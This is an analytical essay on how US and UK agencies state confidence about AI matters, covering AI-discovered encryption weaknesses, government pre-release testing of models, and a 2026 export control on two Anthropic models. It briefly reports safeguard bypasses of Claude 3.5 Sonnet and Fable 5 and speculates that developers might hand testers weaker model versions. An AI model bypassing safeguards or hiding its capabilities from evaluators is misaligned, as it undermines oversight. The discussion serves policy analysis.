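| April 2026 | Entities "principally based in China" | Nothing |
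| August 2026 | "China-linked" hacking group | Possibly a connection, of an unspecified kind |
| September 2026 | "Likely with Chinese government awareness" | It probably knew |

The agencies are willing to use the stronger term when they think they can support it, so their choice of "awareness" in September suggests that they had no evidence of sponsorship they were prepared to defend in public. It could also reflect diplomatic caution, since Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet a few weeks later.

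### The annual assessment and a proposed estimate

ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, is an intelligence product, so Directive 203 clearly applies to it, but its main judgments on Chinese AI read as plain statements. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes it as calling China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and saying China is "driving AI adoption at scale" with its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The agencies also wrote that other powers' "robust progress" is challenging US economic and national security advantages.

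None of these quoted judgments has a probability word or a confidence level, and they hardly need one because few people would dispute them. The 2024 edition forecast that governments were "likely" to exploit generative AI to repress people beyond their borders. That was riskier, because the forecast has a defined probability and could turn out wrong.

Some members of Congress want a fuller assessment. U.S. Congress' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), H.R. 6909, would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to produce a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems, the same kind of document as the estimates on Iraq and Iran. Representatives Vindman and Pfluger introduced the bill on 18 December 2025, and the House referred it to its intelligence committee the same day. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

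The estimate would have to cover bias in Chinese commercial systems, their training data and design, their possible use for surveillance and influence operations, and the risks of their global spread. It could discuss distillation under training data, but the bill does not require an assessment of how capable Chinese models are or why they have improved. An estimate could therefore meet every requirement in the bill without addressing whether distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed. The bill also does not require a public version, so the confidence levels might reach only the members of Congress who receive the estimate.

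## The warnings about AI and encryption, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies behind the distillation advisory, warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but this time the agencies published none of the evidence.

Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. It is secure because nobody can feasibly solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring a very large number, on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve them. Post-quantum cryptography also runs on ordinary computers, but it relies on different problems that cryptographers believe a quantum computer couldn't feasibly solve either.

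### From 30 November to 6 December

At the start of that week, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that underlie two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The papers included a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer. British officials later told reporters that the official warnings concerned something else, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

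In an advisory on 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems handle intelligence, military command and classified data. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They made this assessment with the technology companies involved and did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

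Britain responded on 3 December. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They are keeping their methods secret.

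A day later Axios reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could "with enough compute", according to a partisan summary of the story, Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026).

### What "immediate and widespread" denies

The NSA also said that the AI discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", pose a "significant threat", as quoted in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an AP report published by WSVN. Someone who thought the discoveries added very little to the danger from quantum computers could agree with that statement. "Significant" is also not a term on the American probability scale, and could describe a small chance of a disaster or a large chance of moderate harm.

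The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so the threat could still be one or the other. Two versions of the same Reuters story reported this as a stronger reassurance. The early one, which CNA also carried, said the risk was "not immediate or widespread", and the later one called the threat "significant, but not immediate".

| The actual threat | Agencies: not "immediate and widespread" | Later Reuters version: "not immediate" | Early Reuters version: "not immediate or widespread" |
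|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and widespread | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Immediate but narrow | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Widespread but years away | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Narrow and years away | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A threat could be immediate but narrow. If breaking one key cost $100 million in computing, no criminal would spend that on a bank account, but a government might spend it on another country's military communications. The companies' wording also allows for this case, since a threat to a defence ministry is not obviously a threat "to the public". A narrow attack could still have wide effects. Anyone who broke the key a manufacturer uses to sign its firmware, the basic software built into a device, could make malicious updates look genuine on every device that relies on that key.

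The agencies may not have intended this loophole, because people often say "not immediate and widespread" to mean neither immediate nor widespread. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Whitehouse said there was "no immediate danger", which would rule out an immediate threat of any size. The NSA's technical advice is also some evidence against an immediate threat. Systems that cannot change quickly may temporarily use its older set of approved algorithms, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. The NSA would be unlikely to allow that if it expected the strongest conventional algorithms to fail within months, though it also wants those systems isolated and monitored.

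### A valid discovery of unknown cost

In Heise's account, Whitehouse vouched for the mathematics, and his fullest statement was "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". It is unclear from his quoted remarks whether British mathematicians had checked the argument themselves or relied on American colleagues.

A valid attack on encryption is harmless if nobody has the computing power to carry it out. Anyone could in principle break RSA, a widely used public-key system, by trying every possible factor of the number in the published key, but the search would never finish. If the new discovery cut the work from, say, a trillion years on the largest computers to a billion, it would be valid but nobody would need to do anything, whereas a cut to a month would be an emergency for governments. No official has said where the discovery falls between these hypothetical extremes.

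The phrase "with enough compute" has the same gap, since enough computing power breaks any public-key system. Axios presumably meant an amount that someone could realistically buy. It is also unclear whether the companies would need the computing power to run an attack they already have or to search for a better one with their models. In the second case, the danger depends on a discovery that may never be made.

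Whitehouse added that the discovery, even if unexpected, was broadly "in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating". Planners contemplate many scenarios they consider very unlikely, so readers can't tell from this how surprised the NCSC was. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said in a statement that keeping to the NCSC's deadlines would "significantly increase the likelihood" of protection, which could mean a rise from 20 to 60 percent or from 90 to 99. Neither man used a term from the British probability scale to describe the threat itself.

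### Different audiences, similar deadlines

The US and UK governments look closer when all their dates are compared, although the NSA's "immediately" sounds much more urgent than the NCSC's advice. The NCSC kept its target dates of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for everything else.

| Systems | Target for post-quantum cryptography | Changed after the discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases from 2027, outdated systems gone by 2030 | No |
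| Most important US civilian systems | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | No |
| Other US civilian systems | 2035 | No |
| Highest-priority British systems | 1 January 2031 | No |
| Other British systems | 2035 | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems | First half of 2027 | Yes, from "several years out" |
| Cloudflare's own systems | 2027 | Yes, from 2029 |

ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* had already reported the NSA's dates in October, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the June memo that contains the civilian ones. The British and American targets are almost the same for comparable organisations, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference in audience. The NSA was writing to people who run military and intelligence networks, while the NCSC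 advises the whole country, including small firms that will mostly get the new cryptography through software updates. Horne made a similar distinction, urging organisations with valuable data or critical systems to work towards the deadlines and recommending "a measured approach" for most users. Horne had told the first group to keep to the existing schedules, not to speed them up as Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reported.

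The companies and the NCSC may still have differed in confidence. After a briefing, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, brought its deadline forward by two years. The NCSC also knew about the discovery but did not change its dates, although Whitehouse said it would keep the timeline under review. Changing a deadline is disruptive, so the companies' decisions are better evidence of alarm than the words they used. But the companies control modern software that they can update quickly, and Cloudflare sells security. The NCSC has to set dates that hospitals and factories with old equipment can meet, so it might have kept them even if it had become more worried.

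Whitehouse called the timeline "sufficient in order to manage the risk effectively". Whether it is depends on a date that no official has estimated in public. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so old messages stay exposed after an organisation upgrades. They are safe only if

*m* + *s* < *a*,

where *m* is the number of years until the upgrade is complete, *s* is how long the data must then stay secret, and *a* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. For an organisation that upgrades at the start of 2031 and has to protect its last old messages for ten years, the deadline is soon enough only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2041. Attackers cannot store up forged signatures in the same way, which may be why the American deadline for key exchange comes a year before the one for signatures.

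Whitehouse's one argument that did not depend on secret evidence was that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. For that traffic, *m* is zero. This is reassuring for people browsing the web, but the figure does not measure how sensitive the data is, and the old systems in the other 30 percent may hold some of the data that most needs protecting. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the 2031 date "too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Without a public estimate of *a*, neither Badenoch nor the government can show who is right.

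### The papers that outsiders could check

The NCSC had been far more definite about Anthropic's lattice papers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the agency said that a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". This extremely strong claim has no probability word or confidence rating, but it is easier to assess than anything the agency said about the secret discovery.

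Anthropic had given its results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. A computer doing a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2¹¹⁸. The panel also found that, at the key sizes in use, the new method is far slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Lyubashevsky has an interest in the standards' reputation because IBM developed the algorithms behind both, but that matters little because other cryptographers can repeat the calculation.

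The strong claim covers only the attack in the papers. The panel warned that improvements could change its assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use. Christopher Peikert, a professor at the University of Michigan, thought unstructured lattices now looked more secure. Outsiders could debate this because they had the papers.

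In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had also described attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. An attack like the one on HAWK, which runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, is very easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the discoverer can share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help verify such a result, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

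### The case for secrecy and its cost

Publishing was safe in those cases because no system in use was at risk, but the December discovery concerns algorithms that people rely on now. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but replacing cryptography across a government takes years, and a published method would help attackers throughout that time. Even naming the algorithm could help, because a rival laboratory would know where to direct its own models. This is a strong case for withholding the method. Because replacement takes so long, the secrecy could last into the 2030s, and the two companies have set no date for ending it.

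The official advice contains clues about the weakness being kept secret. The NSA still recommends the cipher AES-256 and the lattice-based standards, so the weakness is probably in the older public-key systems. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, gave two possible explanations in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). One was a faster way to factor numbers or solve a related problem, and the other was that the NSA was worried about lattices. OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out the second three days later, and could probably have done so on 2 December without telling an attacker anything new.

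Some public claims went further than the official warnings. Before any official warning, a rumour spread that AI had broken RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, and Elon Musk repeated it. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticised Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks, according to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. After the warning, a security executive told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that the rumour had probably prompted the NSA to act. National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* (2026) told businesses that AI could already circumvent "existing quantum cryptography". The agencies had not said that AI could already break anything, and the companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected.

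The secrecy also requires outsiders to trust the NSA, which has a poor record on encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator into an official standard, and NIST withdrew its recommendation the next year. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, responded to the December news by predicting that AI would expose more hidden backdoors. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have "always existed", which doesn't fit a deliberately planted flaw, but outsiders can't verify this. Following the advice requires less trust, because NIST chose the new standards after years of public review and the NSA is telling the operators of America's most sensitive systems to use them.

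The NSA reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The request suggests real concern, though an agency might make the same request over a small chance of a very large loss. The companies' statement doesn't mention the request, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) attributes Goldwasser's words to the companies and infers that the companies are still running encryption tests.

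Officials could have revealed more about their confidence without revealing the method. They could have given a probability, with a confidence level, that anyone will be able to break a widely used key before 2031. Rivals would have learned something about how promising the research is, but they could already infer a good deal from the words "significant threat" and a request to stop work. The agencies could also have published a cryptographic fingerprint of their full assessment, a short code that discloses nothing about the text but would let readers detect any later change to it. Once the repairs were finished, the agencies could release the text and let outsiders score it.

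Some people outside the agencies could check the evidence sooner. On 30 November, before the warnings, two Democratic members of Congress asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee for a classified briefing with the companies and officials on whether AI could break encryption. At such a briefing, members could ask how much computing an attack would need, but few could tell whether the answer was right. Independent cryptographers with security clearances could check it if the government and the companies let them see the work.

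## What changes when the developer is a company

Officials could assess the encryption weaknesses because the companies that found them shared their work with the government. Analysts of a foreign weapons programme rarely get such help. Companies also sell their models, so an agency can often test one directly. For both reasons, governments can probably judge a company's AI more accurately than a rival state's weapons. But an American company has rights that limit how its own government can spy on it, and it could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the result. An official finding can also force its product off the market within hours.

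### Two joint tests in 2024

In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025), jointly tested two models before release. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed 13 days later. Each company saw initial findings before releasing its model, but the public saw none until afterward. The institutes did not say in these summaries whether either company had asked for changes.

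The testers said they had a limited period of access, which could mean days or weeks. They ran each model on practice tasks, checked the records for faults in the set-up, corrected the prompts and tools, and then ran the full tests. These covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development for both models, and the strength of safeguards for Sonnet only. The main scores are below, next to the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

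| Test | Sonnet | Best older model, November | o1 | Best older model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

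Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges and the best older model solved 14. That gap is 2.5 percentage points, too small to show a difference when one standard error with 40 tasks is seven or eight. o1 solved 18, including every challenge that any older model had solved, so it did better on all four tasks where its result differed from that of the best older model. If the two models were equally good and each of those four tasks was equally likely to favor either one, all four would still favor the same model one time in eight.

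The older models' scores also help check the tests themselves. In December the institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had tested in November: both versions of Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those models had not changed, but the best score among them rose from 36 to 46 percent on the apprentice tasks and from 47 to 58 percent on general reasoning, and fell from 57 to 49 percent on improving machine-learning models. The testers may have changed the tasks, the scoring or the software through which a model uses its tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their technical report on o1 that the error bars do not cover changes in that software. These shifts of eight to eleven points in a month are larger than most of the gaps between models in the table.

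The public summary for o1 also appears to contain a mistake. It gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 36 percent, ten points below the best older model, while the technical report gives both models 46 percent. The upgraded Sonnet had scored 36 percent in November, so someone may have copied that figure. The summary still included it after an update in February 2025.

The US institute found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice biology research questions, but with software tools, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On biology, o1 did about as well as the best older models. The British institute also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings. Both institutes routinely got past Sonnet's safeguards, and the US institute used only publicly known methods to do so.

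In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The scores could be too low, because the institutes expected users to find better techniques and had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost. They had also deliberately tuned their software mainly for Sonnet, so that they would be less likely to miss a dangerous jump in ability. This bias makes Sonnet's ordinary hacking score more reassuring.

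The o1 results had a more serious limit because OpenAI had supplied an early version that often failed to use its tools properly, and the testers had to build workarounds. These failures may be why o1 scored 50 percent on software engineering when an older model scored 67 percent. The institutes made no claims about any other version, including the one that customers got. Their overall finding, that o1 was roughly on par with older models except in cryptography challenges, was therefore of limited use for judging the model OpenAI had just released.

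### Access in 2026

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of the government.

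Access has therefore improved a good deal since 2024, but the public sees little of the resulting work. Between May and July 2026, CAISI published detailed assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI needs no permission to write about a model that anyone can download, but an American company that shares an unreleased model will want a say in what is published. In June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

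On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that made testing less public. He told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that include nondisclosure and intellectual property protection. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

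The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen earlier than the public release that press accounts usually describe. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still be within the order, which would leave testers little time to elicit a model's full ability. The classified threshold also makes it harder to judge how sure the government is. A model either counts as "covered" or doesn't, so even a reader who learns the result can't tell whether the model barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it.

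The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary part. On 4 August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had shown a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft but did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, but it is much harder to see why it should hide how long it has for testing or what a company may ask it to withhold, since outsiders need to know both to interpret any result.

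### What governments can demand

American intelligence agencies have more freedom to spy on DeepSeek than on OpenAI. Executive Order 12333, which has governed their work since 1981, counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person". The agencies may collect information about such a company only under procedures approved by the attorney general, and they may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the company's domestic activities. For most electronic surveillance in the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 also requires a court order, and to get one the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An American company does not meet that test merely because it is about to finish a very powerful model.

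The agencies may collect information with a company's consent, and in practice they rely on that consent. NSA and CISA experts read the records of o1's hacking tests in 2024 because OpenAI had agreed to the testing. The NSA could try to intercept the same kind of information about an unreleased Chinese model without the developer's consent, but it would probably get only fragments and could not repeat the test.

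The order withdraws its protection from an American-incorporated company if a foreign government directs and controls it. Evidence that the Chinese government directs and controls the US subsidiary of a Chinese AI company could expose the subsidiary to much broader collection. Evidence of "government awareness", which is all the distillation advisory claimed, would not be enough.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it tests models that companies agree to share and models that anyone can download. A company that disliked a published result could refuse access next time, which gives AISI a reason to word its findings gently. AISI's support for the "Critical" rating of the Astra models doesn't look gentle, but OpenAI had already given them that rating, and a finding that a model is extraordinarily powerful may help sales as well as hurt them. A published finding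 that a company strongly disputed would be a better test of AISI's independence.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing powers into law. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later, and its AI Office can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk across the Union, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,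 and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, so the AI Office could send the same demand to DeepSeek as to OpenAI. They generally do not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and they exclude systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU can therefore compel access to models that outsiders can already test to some extent, while the US government gets voluntary access to some models that nobody else outside the company has seen. Neither arrangement guarantees a government access to a company's strongest model.

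### The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. By that Friday night, neither version was available to customers.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" without elaborating. That afternoon, a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required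 a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it cut off all users.

Two news agencies saw the letter and described its reasoning differently. Freifeld (2026), for Reuters, reported that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he "gave no basis" for the restrictions. Export regulations allow Commerce to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick stated that there was such a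 risk but did not give the facts behind that conclusion, so both accounts can be right. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" shows which legal test Lutnick was applying, but not how likely he thought diversion was. The press accounts mention no probability or confidence level. This was very little explanation for a decision that removed a product from hundreds of millions of people.

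The public evidence was also thin. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company later repeated the exercise on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and all the models it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is correct, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 to do anything in Amazon's report.

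The report is poor evidence that the bypass unlocked the model's most dangerous skills, because researchers could have produced these results with either a narrow or a broad bypass. With a broad one, they would probably have shown something more impressive, although Amazon's team had only about two days between the release and the first calls and may not have had time to try. The report did show that the safeguards had a gap, which makes other gaps somewhat more likely.

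Many outsiders sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had shown her the report, which is a reason for slight caution about her view. A group of security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the control, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Reuters counted more than 80 signatures, while AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reported more than 100.

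The government had a better argument than Amazon's report. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that the first bypass was harmless, because a later one could give access to a far more capable model. Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a bypass for a wide range of dangerous tasks. But all this was equally true on 9 June, and sources close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and had not objected. One said it had approved. The argument also doesn't explain why the control covered Mythos 5, which lacked most of Fable's safeguards, so a way around them added no new information about its risks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concerns about unauthorised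 Chinese access among the reported reasons, and these might explain why Mythos 5 was included.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of those who had carried them out. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all of them by the same standard. The department could have begun to answer these questions by giving a confidence rating with a short explanation.

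A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported him saying that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, and confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision. The timing makes his account hard to accept as it stands. If officials evaluated the model before 9 June, they apparently saw no reason to stop the release. If they evaluated it after Amazon's call, they had less than a day. They may have combined an older evaluation with the new report, which would be reasonable, but the call would then have been a large part of the basis for the decision.

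On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, but reserved the right to change his mind. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the export control entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

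The word "now" implies that the risk had changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts may attract attention. Still, the filter deals with one technique, so it would address concerns about Amazon's report but do much less to address concerns about the power of the underlying model.

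Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers and computing power for their research. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the control would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. This suggests officials were partly using the control to make the company cooperate. If so, "unacceptable risk" reflected the state of the negotiation as well as an assessment of the model. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Kessler named CAISI as the government's assessor, so this judgment would be odd if the old safeguards had left an unacceptable risk. However, Anthropic is the only source for it.

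No court has decided whether the control was legal, so the power remains available. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and for years had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), the customer dropped the case once access returned.

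The episode also changed what "voluntary" means in the June executive order. The order creates no licensing requirement, but ten days later the government imposed one under a different law. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. A company that refuses testing can now expect trouble, so official testers will probably see more models before release, but they may also hear fewer objections from companies when their conclusions are wrong.

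### Sources and incentives

An agency that studies a foreign weapons programme depends on satellites, intercepted messages, defectors and sometimes inspectors, and the country being studied tries to block most of these. For a commercial model, the richest source is the model itself, followed by the developer's records and staff, and then by customers and competitors. But nearly all of these people have a financial interest in what the government concludes.

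Developers have reasons to exaggerate both how powerful their models are, to attract customers and investors, and how safe they are, to satisfy regulators. In its June post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that the reported bypass of Fable 5 exposed none of that ability. Both statements may be true, and both helped the company, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale also gave it a reason to be accurate, since a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and prosecution. Saddam Hussein faced no such penalty for letting his rivals believe that Iraq might still have banned weapons.

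The new American arrangements could also encourage companies to make their models look less capable. A model that passes the classified threshold draws a month of official attention, so a developer might give testers an early or poorly adjusted version. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this with o1, but that test shows how much uncertainty a faulty version can add to the result. Unlike weapons analysts, testers can repeat the test on the released model and compare the scores. A company that expects this has much less to gain from submitting a weaker version.

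Competitors and partners are useful sources, but they have their own motives. Amazon stood to lose money by damaging a company it had invested in, and analysts usually give more credit to sources who speak against their own interest. But Amazon also runs a large cloud business, whose customers would suffer if hackers got hold of a powerful tool. The best way to deal with these motives is to check the claim directly. Anthropic could do this in June because it had Amazon's report and access to the models. An analyst in 2002 who doubted an informant's description of an Iraqi laboratory could not have checked it this way.

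Publishing also has different effects. The findings on Iran that the agencies released in 2007 affected diplomacy and sanctions, but no software update could make them obsolete. A company can change its model within days of an official finding, and this is often the purpose of testing. A published result that was correct when the testers wrote it may therefore be wrong by the time anyone reads it. Mistakes also harm different parties. In June, they were Anthropic, its customers and foreign allies who lost a tool for defending their networks, and the company had no formal way to see or contest the evidence before it had to comply.

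### Observability and ownership

An agency can observe some parts of a company or a state better than others, so the usual contrast between open companies and secretive states is too simple.

| | Agencies can observe or test it | Agencies must infer it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Released models, including Chinese open-weight ones | Unreleased models they have no access to, training data, plans |
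| State | Sites and equipment open to inspectors | Secret weapons work, leaders' intentions |

Among states, Iran is the clearest case of outsiders knowing much more about equipment than about intentions. In November 2007, international inspectors could count the centrifuges operating at its declared enrichment plant, just under 3,000 of them. That same month, US intelligence agencies wrote that they did not know whether Iran ultimately intended to build a bomb. The government that owned the centrifuges was also the one whose intentions were in doubt, so ownership cannot explain the difference.

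British and American testers could measure how far Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack, even without the model's weights. But the US agencies could say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew how Moonshot had obtained its training data. Officials also said little about the encryption findings, which came from unreleased models at two American companies, though in that case they seem to have known more than they were willing to publish.

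Open weights can even make official scores for a Chinese company's model easier to check than those for an American company's. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on its own hardware, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and check the result. Only a small circle of people can repeat AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI supplied AISI with a version that had its safeguards switched off. A developer can also alter a model it hosts after testing ends, whereas downloaded weights don't change.

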